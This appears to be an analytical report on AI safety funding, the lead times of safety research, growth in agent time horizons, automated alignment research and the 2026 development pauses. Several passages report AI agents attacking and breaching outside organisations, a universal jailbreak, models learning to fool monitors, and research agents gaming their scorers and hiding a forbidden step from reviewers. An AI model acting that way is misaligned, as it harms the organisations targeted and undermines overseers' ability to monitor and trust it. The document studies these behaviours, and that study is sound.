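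A separate estimate gives a similar figure. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies AI safety received about $450 million to $750 million.

The bulletin's expected grants for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. Much of this is still only planned, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025.

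Governments spend much less. Britain has backed its AI Security Institute with £360 million, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also runs the Alignment Project, which had £27 million from several partners and was funding 60 research projects by February 2026.

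The American centre's $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. The think tank IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on the centre as Britain spends on its own, the centre would receive $850 million.

No developer publishes its safety budget. If each of the 373 people Glass.ai counted cost $1 million a year, including computing, the four companies would spend about $370 million. Adding philanthropy and the two government bodies brings the total to roughly $1 billion.

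### Why the ratio proves little

By these figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $385 on long-lived assets for every dollar that anyone spent on AI safety. If they halved that spending, safety spending would double relative to theirs, even if no one ran any more safety experiments. Much of their spending also serves ordinary cloud customers, and the buildings will last for decades.

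Research budgets are a fairer comparison, and the gap between them is still large but far smaller than 385 to one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, five times the rough total for the whole safety field in 2025.

Estimates of safety's share of published research vary just as widely. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classes 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, or 12%, as work on safety or reliability. The second study covers a narrower field and counts reliability too. Researchers have no accepted standard for what belongs in safety research, as ETO's *How we define AI safety* page acknowledges. ETO's definition must be broad, because 45,000 articles in six years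 is nearly seven a year for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count.

It is also hard to tell whether developers are giving safety a larger share of their research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify the titles of 378 publications from three developers. The share classified as safety fell at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But the method counts a short blog post the same as a year's research, and the fall at Anthropic may only mean that it began to publish more about its products.

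These ratios don't show how much safety research is enough. Good projects going without money are a better sign of a shortage. Coefficient Giving says it can usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones its main donor funds. It wrote this while trying to recruit donors, but it also admitted that it had been slow to fund technical work and was "playing catch-up" in 2025, and that delay leaves researchers less time to use any extra money.

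### How long remedies and tests take

The lead time of safety work is the time from when someone demonstrates a problem to when a remedy comes into use. For a test, the equivalent is how long the test stays useful.

| Case | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task suite | November 2025: models can do many of the tasks | November 2026: results on much longer tasks | 12 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024: OpenAI releases it | February 2026: OpenAI stops reporting scores | 18 |
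| Monitoring at OpenAI | July 2026: its agents attack another company | November 2026: monitoring covers most uses | 4 |

METR was already building longer tasks in late 2025, and it released an enlarged suite in January 2026. This only partly solved the problem, because the best model reached the suite's limit by May and METR did not publish results on much longer tasks until November. For about six months, METR could not reliably place the strongest models on its chart.

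SWE-bench Verified measures programming ability rather than danger, but researchers need tests like it to judge what an agent could do unsupervised. OpenAI took 18 months to establish that many of the benchmark's problems were faulty. It recommended a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation five months later.

The shortest lead time followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause on 20 July. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring its frontier models in most settings by 18 November, including every internal use that involved tools.

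The four-month turnaround was fast partly because the method already existed. In August 2025, METR had published experiments on how well automated monitors catch a model that is hiding what it is doing. The lead time was 15 months counting from those experiments. The incident seems to have shortened the last stage, in which a company decides to pay for a safeguard and installs it everywhere.

Detection and disclosure can also add months. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Outside researchers therefore learned of the earliest events more than three months after they happened.

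A quick fix can also leave outsiders with no time to check it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem before launch, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on the company's word.

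Government budgets move more slowly. The AI Action Plan gave the American centre its tasks in July 2025. The president asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $27 million for the financial year that began in October 2026. Even if Congress approved the full amount on time, the money would arrive 15 months after the tasks. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

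### How far agents advance during a project

Suppose a project studies the best agents available when it begins and takes L months. If time horizons double every T months, the newest agents at the end can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/T)

The table uses three doubling times: about seven months, METR's long-run figure; four months, from several later estimates; and 3.6 months, for models released since 2024 on METR's original tasks.

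| Length of project | T = 7 months | T = 4 months | T = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 23 times | 32 times |

If agents can do one-hour tasks when an 18-month project begins, by its end they would be able to do six-hour tasks at the slowest doubling rate and 32-hour tasks at the fastest. The result therefore depends more on the choice of doubling time than on almost anything else in the calculation.

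The faster rates fit recent history better. In May 2026, Mythos Preview's time horizon was more than twice what METR's long-run trend had predicted, though it was at the edge of what METR could measure.

Growth could now be faster still. If horizons sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR found for Anthropic's benchmark scores, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months, and agents could handle tasks about 370 times longer by the end of an 18-month project. This figure is better read as a caution about how sensitive exponential projections are to the growth rate, since it applies one company's growth on an index to horizons that nobody has measured and assumes that growth continues for 18 months.

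Shorter projects help a great deal because agents' time horizons grow less before the work is finished. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, place six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. If horizons double every four months, they would double only once during the project.

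Their access to unreleased models could shrink the gap further. If Apollo starts studying a model three months before its release and needs four months, its findings come out one month after the release. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

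### Does safety research go out of date that quickly?

The formula assumes that a team never updates the agents it studies. If a team repeats its main experiments on new models halfway through an 18-month project, its results are only nine months old at the end. Halving L reduces the factor to its square root, from 6 to 2.4, from 23 to 4.8 and from 32 to 5.7. Many teams can do this because rerunning an automated test takes little work compared with designing it, but it is harder when the new models can already do everything in the test.

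Longer tasks make oversight harder if people check only the finished work. Suppose an agent makes one important decision for every ten minutes the task would take a person, and one decision in 1,000 is harmful in a way the final check misses.

| Length of task | Decisions per check | Chance of at least one missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 0.6% |
| 6 hours | 36 | 3.5% |
| 32 hours | 192 | 17% |

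The risk per task would stay about the same if harmful decisions became rarer as fast as tasks grew longer. A rising time horizon is only weak evidence that this is happening, because METR's tests score the result and could miss damage done along the way. People could also check the work more often, but that takes time they may not have. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of code changes that received a written comment from a person fell by almost half as output grew.

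Time horizon does not measure danger, though. An agent could spend a week tidying a program's documentation with little chance of hurting anyone, while a single answer about a virus could be dangerous. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which specialists and experienced forecasters estimated that an AI model matching top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Frontier models reached some of those abilities within months of the survey. Researchers who tracked only the length of software tasks would have missed that change.

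Some safety methods also improve as the models they oversee improve. METR gave models a hard science problem in one field and had them try to convince an automated monitor that they were working in another. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning were highly effective when the task required reasoning, mainly because the model nearly always wrote out its plan for fooling them. In software tests, models with longer horizons were better both at monitoring and at evading monitors. A developer can therefore keep the same method and upgrade the monitor along with the agent.

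That method could still fail. METR reports that a model with eight billion weights learned to fool a much larger monitor after training directly against it. Monitoring that depends on written reasoning would also lose much of its value if future models stopped writing down their plans. The factor of 6, 23 or 32 is therefore an upper limit on how outdated a useful monitoring method might become, but it fairly describes how quickly a fixed set of test tasks becomes too short.

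### How much time is there?

Forecasters disagree by more than 20 years. After METR published its study of Anthropic in November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his main scenario for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, to 2027. Mowshowitz reports the change in *AI #194* and thinks many forecasters have overreacted. He sees a substantial risk that in 2027 people will lose the chance to change course, but he advises readers to also prepare for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

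The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, experts gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

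Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Kokotajlo's scenario requires AI to become very good at AI research, which could happen years before it makes an excellent judge or schoolteacher. The panel also answered six months before METR's study came out.

Both forecasts have weaknesses. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so 2050 is probably too late to plan around. A 2027 explosion requires the speed-up at Anthropic to produce further speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated in September that this feedback was not yet strong enough, and METR's evidence comes from one company, which removed much of it from the public version.

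OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. An 18-month safety project that began in November 2026 would finish two months later than that, and five months after the end of 2027, the year Kokotajlo gives. If the panel's experts are right, there is time for about 15 such projects in a row. Larger grants can pay for many projects at once, but a project that builds on another's results still has to wait for them.

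## Automating safety research and slowing development

Safety research would lag less if AI agents did much of the work or if developers built new models more slowly. Developers have promised both since 2023, though OpenAI abandoned its first attempt at automation after less than a year.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wanted to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, check that it behaved as intended, and run many copies of it on the parts of the problem they did not expect people to solve. To test their methods, they planned to train badly behaved models on purpose and see whether the methods detected them.

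OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over the four years. The promise did not cover anything OpenAI bought later. If the company's capacity tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 level would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never delivered the 20%. The episode is therefore evidence about OpenAI's priorities rather than about whether the plan could work.

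Leike moved to Anthropic and continued the work there. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had agents work on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one supervises it, a problem Leike's old team had studied. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers. According to Wen and colleagues, the field has far more promising ideas than people to try them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can help safety researchers as much as they help the people building the next models.

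### Anthropic's test with ten failures and 28 researchers

Anthropic had two more automated safety projects in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

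Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described the method in writing before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

The program used three to five public tests of each behaviour. For each test it calculated

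share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which rewards improvement on every test. Closing 50% of the gap on each of two tests gives 50%, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives only 30%. If a method fails to improve the model on just one test, its overall score is zero. The program also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

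For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the gains carried over to longer conversations with an automated auditor and to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

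Anthropic's team does not treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing the scores. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and luck usually inflates the top score among many noisy measurements. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high.

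Chen and colleagues instead propose that people choose the tests, agents try many methods and people refine the best ones. Cost is a good argument for this. Running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the chips that train the models, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Monitoring software caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, a figure that excludes any cheating it missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the tests, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewing software.

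The method also worked on a much stronger model. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, after which that version scored close to the released one on the ten failures. However, Anthropic did not test whether such fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The company's blog titled the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", fits the evidence better.

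### Safety work that no test can score

Capability researchers can often tell from a score whether a change worked. Safety researchers also have to judge questions that no existing test settles, such as whether a model that behaves well now would still do so when nobody could catch it misbehaving. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), people and agents could overlook the same errors in this work, even if no agent sabotaged it. Developers would then train the next model with a method they wrongly believe works. This would be worse than finding no solution, because developers would know if they had failed to find one.

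Chen and colleagues accept the distinction, which is partly why they chose failures with public tests. Supporters of automation reply that agents can start with work that can be checked and use it to improve the tools for judging everything else, such as methods for catching a model that hides its intentions. That may work, but METR found that models designed no useful tests of AI systems, which supports the objection.

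Automation also has to speed up safety research more than it speeds up model development. Suppose half the work in an 18-month safety project is checkable, and agents do that half ten times faster, so the project takes 9.9 months. If agents' time horizons double every four months, they grow 5.6-fold during the shortened project, compared with 23-fold over the full 18 months. But if AI also made horizons grow 1.9 times as fast, the speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's benchmark scores, they would grow 26-fold during the shortened project. Safety researchers would finish eight months sooner, but the models would have advanced at least as much as they would have in 18 months without automation.

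### From the 2023 pause letter to conditional pledges

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No major developer stopped, and Musk announced xAI that July.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. He compares studying alignment risks in the models of 2023 to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. METR's measurements partly support him, because time horizons grew slowly in the year after GPT-4. A six-month pause would therefore have delayed little of the ability that makes today's agents risky, though it might still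 have given companies and governments practice at pausing development.

Developers instead promised to stop if a model became dangerous before they had safeguards for it. Anthropic made that promise in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its highest risk level that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

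Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That exception applies in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, called "a pledge that never has to be kept".

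### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and moved resources to safety. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the pauses did not delay its products for long.

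Anthropic suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in August. It then delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

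Dozens of engineers who were improving the models' abilities have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the delay.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic's prospectus had also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in October as a risk to investors. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something.

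Anthropic also adopted a waiting rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, so it can use the newest model two weeks earlier. Safety research needs this kind of advantage if automation is to narrow the gap, but Anthropic decides which work counts as safety.

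### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. "Pacing the frontier", also the slogan of an open letter by employees of frontier developers, means building AI slowly enough for safeguards to keep up. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked a company nobody had asked them to attack.

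His plan has three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though they may need government help to do so legally. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

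OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. ETV Bharat notes that Amodei made the call while METR was inside Anthropic, collecting the evidence that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The law would also let the government block models that crossed a set level of ability without better safeguards.

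A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would compare models using common measures such as perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for such shared measures eight days earlier.

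### How much time a pause buys

If horizons double every T months, a pause of L months that stops all progress prevents growth of

2^(L/T) − 1

With T = 4, a two-week pause prevents about 8% growth.

| Length of a complete stop | Growth in horizon it prevents |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8% |
| 6 weeks | 27% |
| 60 days | 41% |
| 90 days | 67% |
| 1 year | 8-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold |

These are upper limits, and none of the pauses in 2026 stopped everything. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a six-week delay to pretraining delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Amodei calls the same delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can set a company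 back weeks against its rivals while giving safety researchers only a few extra days.

A waiting rule slows development more because it applies again with each new model. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day rule, if it stayed in force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Each figure is the middle of a wide range. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer pause.

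Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He does not want to halt training, so the extra time would have to come from slower progress. If horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, eightfold growth would take two years instead of one. Developers would therefore need two years at half speed to gain one year, and four years to gain two. Even if Anthropic's six-week delay counted as a complete stop, it would add about a ninth of a year.

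An extra year would be long enough for three four-month projects in a row, but only two-thirds of an 18-month one. The extra time would help most with safeguards that researchers already know how to build. Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough, and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development.

### The case against slowing down

Many opponents of a slowdown argue that China would overtake the United States. Amodei shares part of this concern, calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies slowed while China kept its current pace, the extra year or two would use up that lead. Lifland concludes that a long slowdown probably needs an international agreement, and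 wants the United States to pause first to show China it is serious.

If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already paid to test. If American companies released models later, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Restricting American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that it would eliminate it. This is a good argument for a slowdown of several months, but a weaker one for a slowdown of two years, which is longer than even the 14-month gap.

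A slowdown would also delay any benefits from new models. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases in five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths. People could keep using existing models during a pause in training, so the harm from a pause depends on how much better the next models would be.

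Enforcement is difficult because one developer could gain by secretly continuing while the others stopped. Amodei thinks voluntary promises are not enough and wants the rules in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and supports Amodei's demand that states remain free to pass stricter laws. Lifland thinks officials would have to make contested judgements about which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He is more optimistic than Amodei about capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

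Some critics also suspect that the calls for a slowdown are marketing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, 11 days after they began trading. But Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of the company's motives, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

Amodei's outside evaluators could settle some of the doubts about secrecy. Anthropic has begun working with them, and they may be able to confirm whether pretraining waits until January. Anthropic will still decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start pretraining.
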